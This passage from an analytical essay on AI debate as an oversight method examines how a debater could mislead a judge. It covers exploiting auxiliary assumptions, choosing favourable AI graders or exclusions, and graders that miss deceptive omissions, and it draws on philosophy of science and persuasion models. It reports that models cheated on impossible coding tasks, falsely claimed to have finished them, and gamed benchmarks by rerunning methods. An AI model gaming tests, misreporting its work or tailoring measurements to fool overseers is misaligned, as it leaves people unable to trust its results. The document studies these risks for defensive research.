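These findings weaken the case that design explains most sponsors' wins, but they do not rule design out. Oostrom could adjust only for features recorded in the data, so the adjustments would miss any unrecorded confound. The comparison also keeps the pair of drugs fixed, which leaves out any advantage from choosing a weak competitor, and Oostrom found separately that sponsors do choose weaker ones. Among the antipsychotic trials, about a quarter of the data, the effect of sponsorship was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A more recent meta-analysis, *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?*,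 found no average advantage for sponsored drugs in how many patients stopped treatment, whether or not patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug.

Having a trusted party run the experiment prevents ordinary publication bias, but a debater that can predict results can create an equivalent bias by proposing only an experiment that will favour it, and no registry would list the experiments it decided not to propose.

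Heres and colleagues suggest that a sponsor ask its competitor to set the dose and schedule for the competitor's drug, since each manufacturer knows its product best. In a debate, the opponent could likewise specify the conditions that give its own answer a fair chance.

### A claim never faces a test alone

A trial against a weak competitor may correctly show that one drug beat another, but it supports the claim that the winner is the best drug available only if the loser was the best of the rest. That condition is an auxiliary assumption, which is something besides the claim itself that must be true for the result to bear on the claim.

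Even the best-established theories need such assumptions to predict anything. Newton's laws of motion and gravity do not say where a planet will be next Tuesday. An astronomer must also assume something about the planet's present position, the masses of the other bodies nearby and the behaviour of the telescope. The philosopher of science John Worrall notes that Pierre Duhem had explained the consequence in detail by 1906. If a claim H predicts an observation O only together with auxiliary assumptions A, then

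- H and A together imply O.
- O does not occur.
- Therefore H and A are not both true.

When a prediction fails, logic does not show whether the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine later argued that our beliefs face experience "as a corporate body", and his view and Pierre Duhem's earlier one are together known as the Duhem–Quine thesis. Gershman (2019) describes it as the view that the problem of assigning blame has no solution. The discovery of Neptune shows why it can be reasonable to blame an auxiliary assumption. When Uranus departed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet. They found the missing planet close to where the theory predicted.

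A proposer can use Duhem's point to make a true claim look false. Suppose the opponent is defending H, the claim that the training method makes large models less deceptive. The proposer offers a test on a small model with a short training run, because a full-sized test would cost too much. Both sides agree on the prediction O, that the small model will give at least one-fifth fewer deceptive answers. The test depends on the auxiliary assumption A, that a method which works on large models will also show its effect in a small one after a short run. The proposer knows that A is doubtful, because small models tend not to learn from this kind of training, so O may fail even if H is true.

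The judge starts with a probability of 0.6 for H. The prediction has a probability of 0.95 if both H and A are true, and 0.1 otherwise, since deceptive answers sometimes become less common by chance. The judge gives A a probability of 0.95, when 0.3 would be right. The two probabilities of O if H is true are therefore

judge: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.9075

correct: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.355.

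The runner reports, truthfully, that deceptive answers did not become less common. If H is false, this had a probability of 0.9. If H is true, the judge thinks it had a probability of 1 − 0.9075 = 0.0925, and the new probability of H is

0.6 × 0.0925 / (0.6 × 0.0925 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.13.

With the right probability for A, it is

0.6 × 0.645 / (0.6 × 0.645 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.52.

The judge should still slightly favour the opponent but decides firmly for the proposer. The judge treats the result as nearly ten times as probable if H is false as if H is true, but the correct ratio is 1.4.

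The proposer did not need to make the judge so confident. With these numbers, a failed prediction should bring H below 0.5 whenever A is more than about 35% likely. A judge who gave A a 50% chance would put H at 0.44 and still decide for the proposer, so the opponent could not win by raising vague doubts about the small model. It would have to persuade the judge that A is probably false.

### How to share the blame

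Every experiment rests on auxiliary assumptions, so relying on them is not in itself a flaw. If it were a sufficient objection, the judge would have to reject every design, and a debater could escape any unwelcome result by blaming an assumption. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists protect the central part of a theory this way. *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (Mayo, 1996) points out that Lakatos conceded they could defend any theory like this. Researchers who disagree and test their views together have run into similar disputes. The small-model test is misleading because the judge trusts A far more than the evidence warrants.

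Bayesian philosophers, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability, think the blame for a failed prediction can be divided rationally between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) discusses an example from astronomy. Old observations implied that the moon was gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and astronomers celebrated. In the nineteenth century Adams corrected a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and gave up the assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Tidal friction slows the earth's rotation, which makes the moon seem to go faster.

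Dorling argues that they were right to do so. Let T be Newton's theory, with a prior probability of 0.9, and A the assumption that these effects are negligible, with a prior of 0.6. Let E be the observed speeding-up. If T and A were both true, E could not happen. If A is false, some unknown influence is at work, and E is about equally probable whether T is true or not. If A is true and T is false, E needs a rival theory that predicts it, and Dorling estimates that such theories made up only about 2% of the probability that astronomers gave to Newton's rivals. After cancelling a factor that all the remaining cases share, the relative probabilities of E are

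if T is true: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

if T is false: 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.412.

These are almost equal, so the probability of Newton's theory barely changes, from 0.9 to about 0.897. The probability of the auxiliary assumption falls much further, from 0.6 to about 0.003.

The observation lowered the assumption's probability more than the theory's mainly because the theory's rivals could hardly explain the observation any better. To show that the assumption's lower starting probability was not the main reason, Dorling starts instead with 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the assumption. The theory still falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.07. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories could easily explain rising living standards, so the failed prediction counted heavily against Marx's theory.

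An experiment in a debate is usually closer to the Marx case. The proposer's answer competes with the opponent's claim, and the proposer chooses a test whose result that answer predicts. In the small-model test, the failure had a probability of 0.9 if the method did not work. The opponent's claim therefore lacks the protection that Newton's theory had, and the opponent can defend it only by casting doubt on A.

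The philosopher Michael Strevens has proposed a different Bayesian treatment, which isolates the effect of learning that H and A are not both true. If the two are independent, the new probability of H is

P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A)).

The more probable A was before the test, the more the failure lowers the probability of H. With a prior of 0.6 for H, the formula gives 0.07 if A's prior was 0.95 and 0.51 if it was 0.3. The earlier results of 0.13 and 0.52 are higher because that test could have failed even if H and A were both true. In the case of the moon, Strevens's formula would lower the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78. Dorling's figure is higher because it also accounts for how badly the rival theories explained the observation. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two treatments and favors Dorling's.

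Neither treatment can protect a judge whose probability for A is wrong, as the judge's own calculation about the small-model test shows.

| | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability of H | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Judge's probability of A | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Correct probability of H | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Correct probability of A | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The judge has applied the rules of probability correctly but blamed the true claim. Worse, the judge remains confident in the false assumption and may accept it again in the next debate.

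In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo makes the more general complaint that the Bayesian approach reconstructs how people with given beliefs would assign blame but does not establish which hypothesis deserves it. In her book she called the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem", a label that Hartmann (2024) describes as somewhat pejorative. Hartmann defends Bayesian methods in science but doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution. Mayo's complaint is stronger in a debate than in the history of astronomy. Dorling could show that his conclusion held under large changes in the starting probabilities, whereas the verdict on the training method depends on a probability that the proposer has a strong incentive to distort.

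Mayo's alternative is to test the auxiliary assumptions separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute theories, and likewise argues that scientists can test auxiliaries and take account of how well they have held up. A Bayesian can agree, because a separate test is also the best way to correct a bad prior. In the small-model dispute, the runner could try a different method, already known to reduce deception in large models, in the same short run on the small model. Deceptive answers should become less common with probability 0.95 if A is true and 0.1 if it is false. One failure would lower the judge's probability for A from 0.95 to 0.51, and a second failure with another known method would lower it to about 0.06.

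Such a check also relies on an auxiliary assumption, that the known methods need about as much training as the disputed one. The debaters could dispute this too, and any further check would rest on more assumptions. But the judge only needs to check the assumptions that could reverse the verdict, and with these numbers a fairly rough test of A would be enough.

### Rival causes and broken links

A confound is something other than the claimed cause that could produce the result, so the result can appear even though the claim is false. To find one, the judge should ask what else differs between the conditions. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, and if one of these is false, the result can fail to appear even though the claim is true. The judge should therefore also ask what else would have to be true for the claim to predict this result.

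The two questions lead to different repairs. In the small-model test, the models could differ only in their training and receive the same questions, settings and instructions. Comparing the two conditions would not reveal the problem, because both use a small model and a short training run. Repeating the test on a large model with a full training run would fix this, but it would not fix an instruction that told only one of the models to be brief.

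The distinction between confounds and auxiliary assumptions is not perfectly sharp. Any conclusion from a comparison assumes that the conditions do not differ in some other important way, so the absence of confounds is an auxiliary assumption. Some flaws also fit both descriptions. If a trial gives too much risperidone, the side effects are a confound because they could explain why the competing drug did better. The conclusion also depends on the false assumption that each drug was given at a suitable dose. Either way, the fix is to change the dose.

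## Measurements the judge cannot audit

The tests of the training method have so far relied on a count of deceptive answers. If the proposer decides how to count them, the experiment can mislead through its scoring, even if the two conditions differ only in the training and the model is the right size.

### What a measurement choice settles

A measurement choice covers what the runner counts, which instrument takes the readings, how a reading becomes a score, and which cases the runner leaves out. In the dispute about deception, the proposer might want to count answers that mislead the user. A second AI model, the grader, would rate each answer's honesty from 0 to 100, and any answer rated below 30 would count as deceptive. The runner would discard any answer the grader could not follow.

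Any of these details can affect the result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a cut-off of 30 for misaligned behaviour and repeats the analysis with cut-offs from 10 to 50 to check whether the models' ranking changes.

Exclusions are easy to overlook because they look like routine data cleaning. In one analysis, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used two AI models to rate 893 transcripts of safety tests. One grader declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, while the other declined 9. The researchers kept transcripts with one rating and dropped those with none. They disclosed all this, but a proposer who knew which topics a grader refuses could use those refusals to keep a model's worst behaviour out of the results.

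Exclusions can reverse a comparison. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives the conditions for this in studies of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In an invented example, one model's reasoning is faithful 50% of the time, and the model answers correctly in 90% of the faithful cases and 30% of the others. A second model's reasoning is faithful 60% of the time, and the model answers correctly in 60% of cases whether or not the reasoning is faithful. If the runner counts only correct answers, the first model appears faithful in 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75% of cases and the second in 60%, so the less faithful model looks better.

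### Why the judge may be unable to check

To audit a measurement, the judge must check it without relying on the proposer's word. This may be impossible because the judge lacks access to the grader, the answers or the records. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of AI graders debate which of two answers was better, and in one pairing the accuracy of the verdicts rose by 32 percentage points. But their program saved the verdicts without the text, and it recorded "A" whenever it could not parse a grader's first verdict. They therefore could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate, and they say that nobody could without rerunning the experiment.

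A judge who can see all of the model's answers may still not know enough to evaluate them. If the answers are about protein chemistry, a judge who knows little chemistry can read every one without noticing that one leaves out the fact that matters. An expert could help, unless the debaters know more than any available expert.

The judge may also have no independent standard to check a measurement against. No set of deceptive answers is accepted by everyone as a reference, the way a known weight is for testing a scale. *Metrology for AI* (2019) notes that many sciences lack true values for comparison, and that one important approach is to calibrate different instruments against each other. Sometimes a standard is possible but impractical to produce. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models admit in their reasoning that a hint influenced their answer, had more than 3,000 cases to classify.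 Its researchers considered it impractical to label them all by hand, so they compared two automated graders instead.

Closer reading cannot always make up for a missing standard. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gives a short proof about AI agents that analyse data. Two agents can take the same steps and reach the same conclusion, even though only one would have changed its mind if the data had been different. A grader that reads only this run sees identical text from both, so it must give them the same score and can't tell whose conclusion rests on the evidence. To tell them apart, someone has to run both agents again on altered data. Deception raises a similar difficulty, because a false statement may be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model believes.

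### A grader that misses omissions

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. An intelligence test might give each person the same score every time and still measure something else, such as practice at taking tests. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a metric for AI systems in use can likewise be consistent and accurately reported without identifying the capability that people want to compare. Running an experiment honestly therefore does not guarantee construct validity.

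Suppose the grader in the dispute about deception detects 90% of outright lies but only 20% of misleading omissions, and never marks an honest answer as deceptive. Suppose also that 20% of answers are deceptive both before and after the training. Before training, 80% of the deceptive answers are lies and 20% are omissions. Afterwards, 10% are lies and 90% are omissions. The expected counts for 1,000 answers are as follows.

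| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outright lies | 160 | 20 |
| Lies the grader detects | 144 | 18 |
| Misleading omissions | 40 | 180 |
| Omissions the grader detects | 8 | 36 |
| All deceptive answers | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Deceptive answers the grader detects | 152 (15.2%) | 54 (5.4%) |

Measured deception falls by 64%, far more than the one-fifth that the agreed rule requires. Even if actual deception had more than doubled, to 45% of answers, the grader would have detected it in only 12.1% of answers with the new mix, which would still be the required one-fifth drop in measured deception.

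If the grader detected half of all deception, whatever its form, it would report half the true rate before and after training, and the percentage change would be correct. In the example, though, the share it detects falls from 76% to 27% because the training changes the form of the deception. The questions, settings and grader are the same in both conditions, so a judge who compared them would find no difference except the training.

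A judge who can recognise omissions could discover the problem by reading some of the answers the grader passed. Before training, 48 of the 848 passed answers are deceptive, or about 6 in a random sample of 100. After training, 146 of 946 are, or about 15 in 100. The judge may not have the access and competence this check requires.

Real graders have made mistakes like this. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares two sets of instructions for a grader. With the yes-or-no version, the grader passed partial omissions as truthful, especially in the answers of a model that had learned under pressure to deceive. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), when an answer contained both a fabrication and an omission, the grader sometimes recorded only the fabrication. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked AI graders against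 6,442 human-verified samples, describes the more general problem that a grader validated on one model's outputs does worse on another's. Training also changes the model, so a grader that was accurate before training may not be accurate afterwards.

### When the grader changes, so does the result

AI models now do much of the grading in safety research, and studies from 2026 show that results can depend heavily on which grader is used. *Lie to Me* applied two graders to the same cases. One combined a text search with a majority vote of three AI models, and the other was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4. The first classified 82.6% of the cases as faithful and the second 69.7%. For hints that relied on the tested model's tendency to please the user, the figures were 97.3% and 53.9%.

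The choice of grader can also change which model ranks first. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under the combined grader (98.9%) but seventh under the Sonnet grader (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order, but with only twelve models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90. The models at the top and bottom were mostly stable, and the largest disagreements were in the middle. The twelve models and two graders seem to be the same as those in *Lie to Me*, so the two papers are better treated as one piece of evidence.

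Other researchers have found similar differences between graders when measuring whether models comply with harmful requests. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 graded the same 190 conversational turns. GPT-4o recorded compliance in 12.1% of them and GPT-5.2 in 4.7%. In all 14 turns where they disagreed about whether a model had complied, GPT-4o recorded compliance and GPT-5.2 did not. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that several graders' verdicts were only moderately correlated, and warns that an improvement measured by one grader may not show up when another is used.

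None of these studies shows that anyone picked a grader to get a particular result. MUSE, for instance, uses the stricter grader, partly because GPT-4o was also among the models under test. But a proposer that can predict each grader's verdicts could try several privately and specify whichever favours its answer, just as it could choose among twenty sound tests.

Taking a vote among several graders helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues asked a small model which of two answers was better, and it was right 46.3% of the time. A majority of five votes from the same model was right 48.2% of the time. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. More capable graders were less biased, but one of the better ones still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

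Giving the grader a better definition may not be enough either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI graders and found that they could learn from new information but mostly kept to their existing idea of safety when the instructions defined it differently. If the same holds for deception, the grader could keep passing omissions even if the written design defined them as deceptive.

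### The experimenters' regress

When two graders disagree, the judge can't tell which is more accurate without knowing which answers are deceptive, and the graders were supposed to find that out. The sociologist Harry Collins described this circularity in physics and called it the experimenters' regress. According to the summary of his argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), scientists consider a result correct if a good instrument produced it, and an instrument good if it produces correct results.

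Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, explains that experimenting is a skill nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone did an experiment properly is to look at the result. If the result is in dispute, repeating the experiment will not settle it, because each side can call the other's work incompetent.

Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, tiny disturbances in space that physicists hoped to detect with large metal bars. Joseph Weber claimed to have found them, but six other experiments did not. Nobody had observed a gravitational wave before, so scientists did not agree on what a working detector should register. Collins argues that the negative results alone did not end Weber's claims, and that certain scientists also had to work hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

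Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, replies that calibration can break the circle. Experimenters calibrate an instrument by feeding it a signal they already understand and checking whether it responds correctly. Weber's critics detected pulses of known energy that they sent into their own detectors, but neither they nor Weber could detect such pulses with Weber's method of analysis. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and found no waves when they applied Weber's method to their own data. Weber had admitted a programming error that generated false coincidences between his two detectors. Franklin concludes that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results, even though they followed no formal rule.

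Collins answers that the pulses need not have ended the dispute, because one could argue about whether they resemble a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the calibration. He also denies having claimed that the critics were irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin considers the case atypical of experiments in physics.

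Both men's points apply to the grader. Calibration leaves the judge with a smaller question, whether the test cases resemble the real ones, but the proposer can exploit that too by choosing the test cases. The grader will detect 90% of outright lies, 76% of the mixture that the model produced before training, and 27% of the later mixture. All three figures would be genuine. A known-answer trial, which runs the proposed design on cases where the truth is already known, would protect the judge only if those cases included the kinds of deception that the training might produce.

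In September 2015, physicists finally made a detection of gravitational waves that nearly all of them accepted. Collins writes that they can now use the outcome of a gravitational-wave experiment to judge whether it was competent.

### Alignment is measured through proxies

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, are further from having an accepted standard. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot safely give an advanced system the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Instead, they use measurable proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with deliberately planted faults, and attempts to read a model's internal states. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the system people will actually use.

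Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. If people train AI systems to do research that earns their approval, they will correct the mistakes they notice and leave the ones they don't. The remaining mistakes may also differ from those human researchers make. For example, an AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. AI researchers that share training data and internal parameters may also repeat the same mistake across many studies. Ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe could all depend on one false theory of how models behave. In most fields later work would expose such an error, but here developers might release a dangerous system first.

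This argument does not require an AI system that is trying to mislead anyone. A debater rewarded for winning also has a motive.

The evidence for the argument is indirect so far. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished them in 29% of cases. People caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their prediction concerns harder tasks and more capable systems. They also doubt that debate in its current form would solve the problem, because some of the smaller questions would still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately faulty model is to the real one.

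### What benchmarks and audits can check

Work at Anthropic in 2026 offers a partial answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, accept the worry about tasks that are hard to supervise but argue that some alignment work is different, because an objective benchmark decides whether a fix succeeds. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, in small models. For each failure the agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks. The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement achieved,

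(score − original score) / (1 − original score),

so a method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. The agents received a geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

The researchers then tested the leading methods in ways the agents had not optimised for. On a benchmark hidden from the agents, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a grader scores the conversation.

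These checks protect well against a method that improves test scores without changing the model's behaviour more widely. The hidden benchmark was useful because agents that optimised a single benchmark found methods that did not generalise. The researchers also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

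The checks might not expose the grader in the invented example. A hidden benchmark shows whether an improvement carries over to new questions, but if its scoring also overlooks omissions, the false improvement will appear there too. Chen and colleagues define deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. By that definition, a method that turned lies into misleading omissions could count as a success. The Petri audits look for the same behaviour as the benchmarks, and in the main experiments one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both invented the situations and scored them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also finds that the behaviour such audits bring out can depend on the context given to the auditing model.

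The test for unwanted side effects was also known to miss some declines in capability, because it rejected a method only if a capability score fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but every method passed. Anthropic also notes in its summary that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training. Another version of the report has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

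Anthropic's agents also had less freedom than a proposer in a debate. People inspected about 25 questions and 25 responses from each benchmark before choosing which to use, and the agents could only try to improve the scores. Bowkis and colleagues expect more hidden errors once AI systems design the measures too, because a flaw in a measure affects all the research that relies on it. Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes in *Three types of automated alignment work* that designing such measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and that AI systems may be slower to take it over because there is no clear signal of progress. He adds that people might become better at building aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are, in which case optimising the best available measure could make matters worse.

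## The argument that an opponent will expose a bad design

A judge may not notice that a test depends on a doubtful assumption or that a grader overlooks omissions. But the opponent may know as much as the proposer and wants the proposer to lose, so it has reason to point out such a flaw. A supporter of debate can therefore argue that misleading designs will not survive. The argument has five premises:

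1. The opponent gains by exposing the flaw.
2. The opponent can find it.
3. The opponent can state it in a form the judge can check.
4. The judge gives the objection due weight.
5. All this happens before the run, at an acceptable cost.

If all five hold, the judge either rejects the flawed design or reads its result correctly, and a proposer that expects this has no reason to offer a flawed design. If any one fails, the flaw can mislead the judge.

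The premises must hold very reliably to deter the proposer. In the dispute about whether a training method makes an AI model less deceptive, suppose the method does not work and the proposer claims it does. The flawed test from the running example comes out positive with probability 0.6, and a sound test with probability 0.05. Let c be the probability that the opponent exposes the flaw, and suppose the proposer then loses. The proposer wins with probability 0.6 × (1 − c) by offering the flawed test and 0.05 by offering a sound one, so the flawed test is the better choice unless c is at least 11/12, or about 92%. If each of the five premises is equally likely to hold given that the earlier ones do, that likelihood must be at least 98.3% for c to be that high. At 90% each, the opponent would expose only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of flawed designs.

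### Why the opponent should want to object

The first premise follows from the payoffs. Suppose the opponent correctly argues that the training method does not work. If it says nothing about the flawed test, it loses whenever the test comes out positive, which is 60% of the time. If it convinces the judge that the false-alarm rate is 0.6, a positive result raises the judge's probability that the method works only to 0.39, so the opponent's chance of winning rises from 40% to 100%. An opponent that cares only about winning would therefore object, so the premise doesn't require the opponent to be honest.

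Kovařík and Carey simplify their model by relying on the same incentive. Their debaters make claims about single facts and could in principle lie, but the analysis leaves lying out because a debater does not benefit from a lie that the opponent can point to and the judge can test and penalise. For example, a debater who misreports the weight of a parcel loses once the judge weighs it.

A misleading design may contain no false statement of that kind. The proposer does falsely imply that the test would rarely support a useless method, and the opponent gains by pointing this out. But the judge can't check the test's false-alarm rate by looking up one fact. The argument about lies therefore supports the first premise for experiments but does not establish the third.

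### Feature debate

Feature debate is a simple model in which Kovařík and Carey work out when such incentives lead to the truth. A world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function f of those features, also between 0 and 1. The debaters give answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has had N turns. The judge starts with correct prior probabilities and updates correctly on every revealed value, but does not allow for the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal. If the judge's final estimate is f̂, the first debater receives

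u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second receives the negative of this. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

The debater who is right wins if f depends on no more than N features, because either debater can reveal all of them without help and the other cannot prevent it. Suppose that f is 1 for a sound design and 0 for an unsound one, and that soundness depends on five choices, each of which would change what the result shows if it were wrong. With five turns, a debater who is right about the design can go through all five.

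The debate can fail badly if there is even one more relevant feature than each debater has turns. In one example, each debater has N turns, and f is 1 if N + 1 features all equal exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. In the actual world, they all equal 1. The debater defending the truth can reveal only N of them. The two debaters have enough turns between them to reveal the rest, but the other has no incentive to help and spends its turns on irrelevant features. If the judge's prior for each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, a value of exactly 1 has probability zero. The judge's estimate therefore stays at 0 as long as one of these features is hidden, and the error is 1, the largest possible.

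In another example, each of the N + 1 features is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and f is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Odd and even remain equally likely until every feature is known, so either debater can keep the judge's estimate at ½ by revealing no features. Since the true answer is always 0 or 1, the error is ½.

These failures also affect which answers the debaters give. A debater does best with the answer the judge will end up believing, so in the first example both answer 0, and in the second both answer ½. When their answers match, the formula gives both a payoff of zero whatever happens, so neither has a reason to correct the judge, even though the payoffs are zero-sum.

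### Designs with more choices than turns

The first example is less worrying for misleading designs than it may seem. A design is sound only if every choice it depends on is sound, so the opponent needs only one turn to show that one of them is bad. Having more choices than turns is mainly a problem for a proposer with a sound design, because the proposer cannot show that every choice is sound. A judge who demands this will reject good experiments.

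Design choices that interact are harder to judge. A grader that overlooks omissions may make the training method look too good, while giving the treated model an unusually hard set of questions makes the method look worse. The judge can't tell from one of these flaws alone whether the final count is too favourable. When the opponent exposes a bias in one direction, the proposer can point to a bias in the other. If there are more such choices than turns, the judge may never hear enough to work out the net effect, as in the example with odd and even numbers.

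A proposer could also spread a weakness over many small flaws. Kovařík and Carey analyse debates in which the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, each of which multiplies the judge's odds by its own likelihood ratio. Debaters then do best to use their strongest arguments. Suppose that the odds that a design is sound start at 1 to 1 and each debater has three turns. The proposer has three good points, each of which multiplies the odds by 4. The opponent knows of ten small flaws, each of which halves them. The judge hears three arguments from each side and arrives at odds of

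4³/2³ = 8 to 1 in favour of the design.

All the evidence together would give

4³/2¹⁰ = 1 to 16.

The opponent ran out of turns, so the judge put the probability that the design was sound at 89%, when it should have been 6%. Every argument was true, and the judge weighed each one correctly.

Short debates work better when a few features matter much more than the rest. In another version of the model, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on. If each debater gets N turns, the error is at most L/2ᵐ, where m is the square root of N rounded down. The error is therefore at most L/8 with nine turns each and at most L/32 with twenty-five. But the proposer picks the design and can avoid one in which a few choices matter much more than the rest.

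A debater can also waste its opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe an argument that raises an unlikely problem, which the opponent can dispel only by revealing further facts. If the opponent has ten turns and needs two to answer each of three such arguments, it has four left to point out the flaws in the design.

One partial check is to hold the debate in both orders. If the judge gives the design a 0.8 chance of being sound when the proposer speaks last and a 0.3 chance when the opponent does, at least one figure must be wrong by at least 0.25. Kovařík and Carey treat a large difference as a sign that the debate is not tracking the truth. A small difference is less informative. In the example where every feature had to equal 1, the judge's estimate was 0 in both orders and completely wrong.

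### Competition between persuaders

Media-ownership rules, free-speech law and adversarial courts reflect a long-held view that competing persuaders inform their audience, as Gentzkow and Kamenica note in their slides *Competition in persuasion*. Economists have tried to work out when this is true.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies people who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information, which they can withhold but not falsify. If the decision maker is sophisticated and knows which facts are relevant and what each party wants, competition between the parties may be unnecessary, because the decision maker can treat a party's silence about a fact as a sign that the fact is unfavourable to that party. Competition is not generally enough for a less sophisticated or less well-informed decision maker, but it can help if the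 parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

To see why opposed interests help, suppose two parties know all the facts and want opposite decisions. If the judge is about to make a decision that the full facts would not support, one party would benefit from the judge knowing them and can supply them. The truth wins in feature debate with enough turns for the same reason. This argument assumes that at least one party can show the judge everything relevant, and that the judge then draws the right conclusion. But the judge of an experiment may have all the files and still misunderstand what the result would show.

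*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) models senders who choose which information to produce, as debaters do when they propose experiments. In this model, a sender can always add to the information that the others provide but cannot take any away, so the outcome is stable only if no sender would gain by revealing more.

The prosecutor who got 60 defendants convicted, only half of them guilty, would do much worse against a defence lawyer who can also investigate and wants as few convictions as possible. If the defence proves one of the 60 guilty, only 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty. That is fewer than half, so the judge acquits all 59, and convictions fall from 60 to 1. The defence can do the same with any group that mixes the guilty and the innocent, so the prosecutor does best to identify the guilty with certainty and convict 30.

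Gentzkow and Kamenica show that more competition among senders tends to increase the information revealed. If some senders play a zero-sum game and their payoffs depend on the judge's beliefs in a sufficiently nonlinear way, revealing everything is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone.

The result assumes that the senders start with no private information, choose at the same time, do not randomise, and can run any experiment at no cost. It also assumes that they can correlate their experiments in any way, as the defence does when it investigates the same people the prosecutor has labelled. A later version, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), reaches a similar conclusion when senders see their own results privately and then send verifiable messages about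 them. But the published version of *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general when senders have a more limited choice of signals.

A debate about an experiment violates many of these conditions. The debaters know things about the world that the judge doesn't, experiments cost money, and Kovařík and Carey's game allows only one. The proposer also moves first. *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders* (Fei Li and Peter Norman, 2018) shows that adding a sender can reduce the information revealed if the senders act in sequence, randomise, or cannot correlate their signals freely. For instance, a sender that would reveal something on its own may reveal nothing if it expects the next sender to respond with more damaging information.

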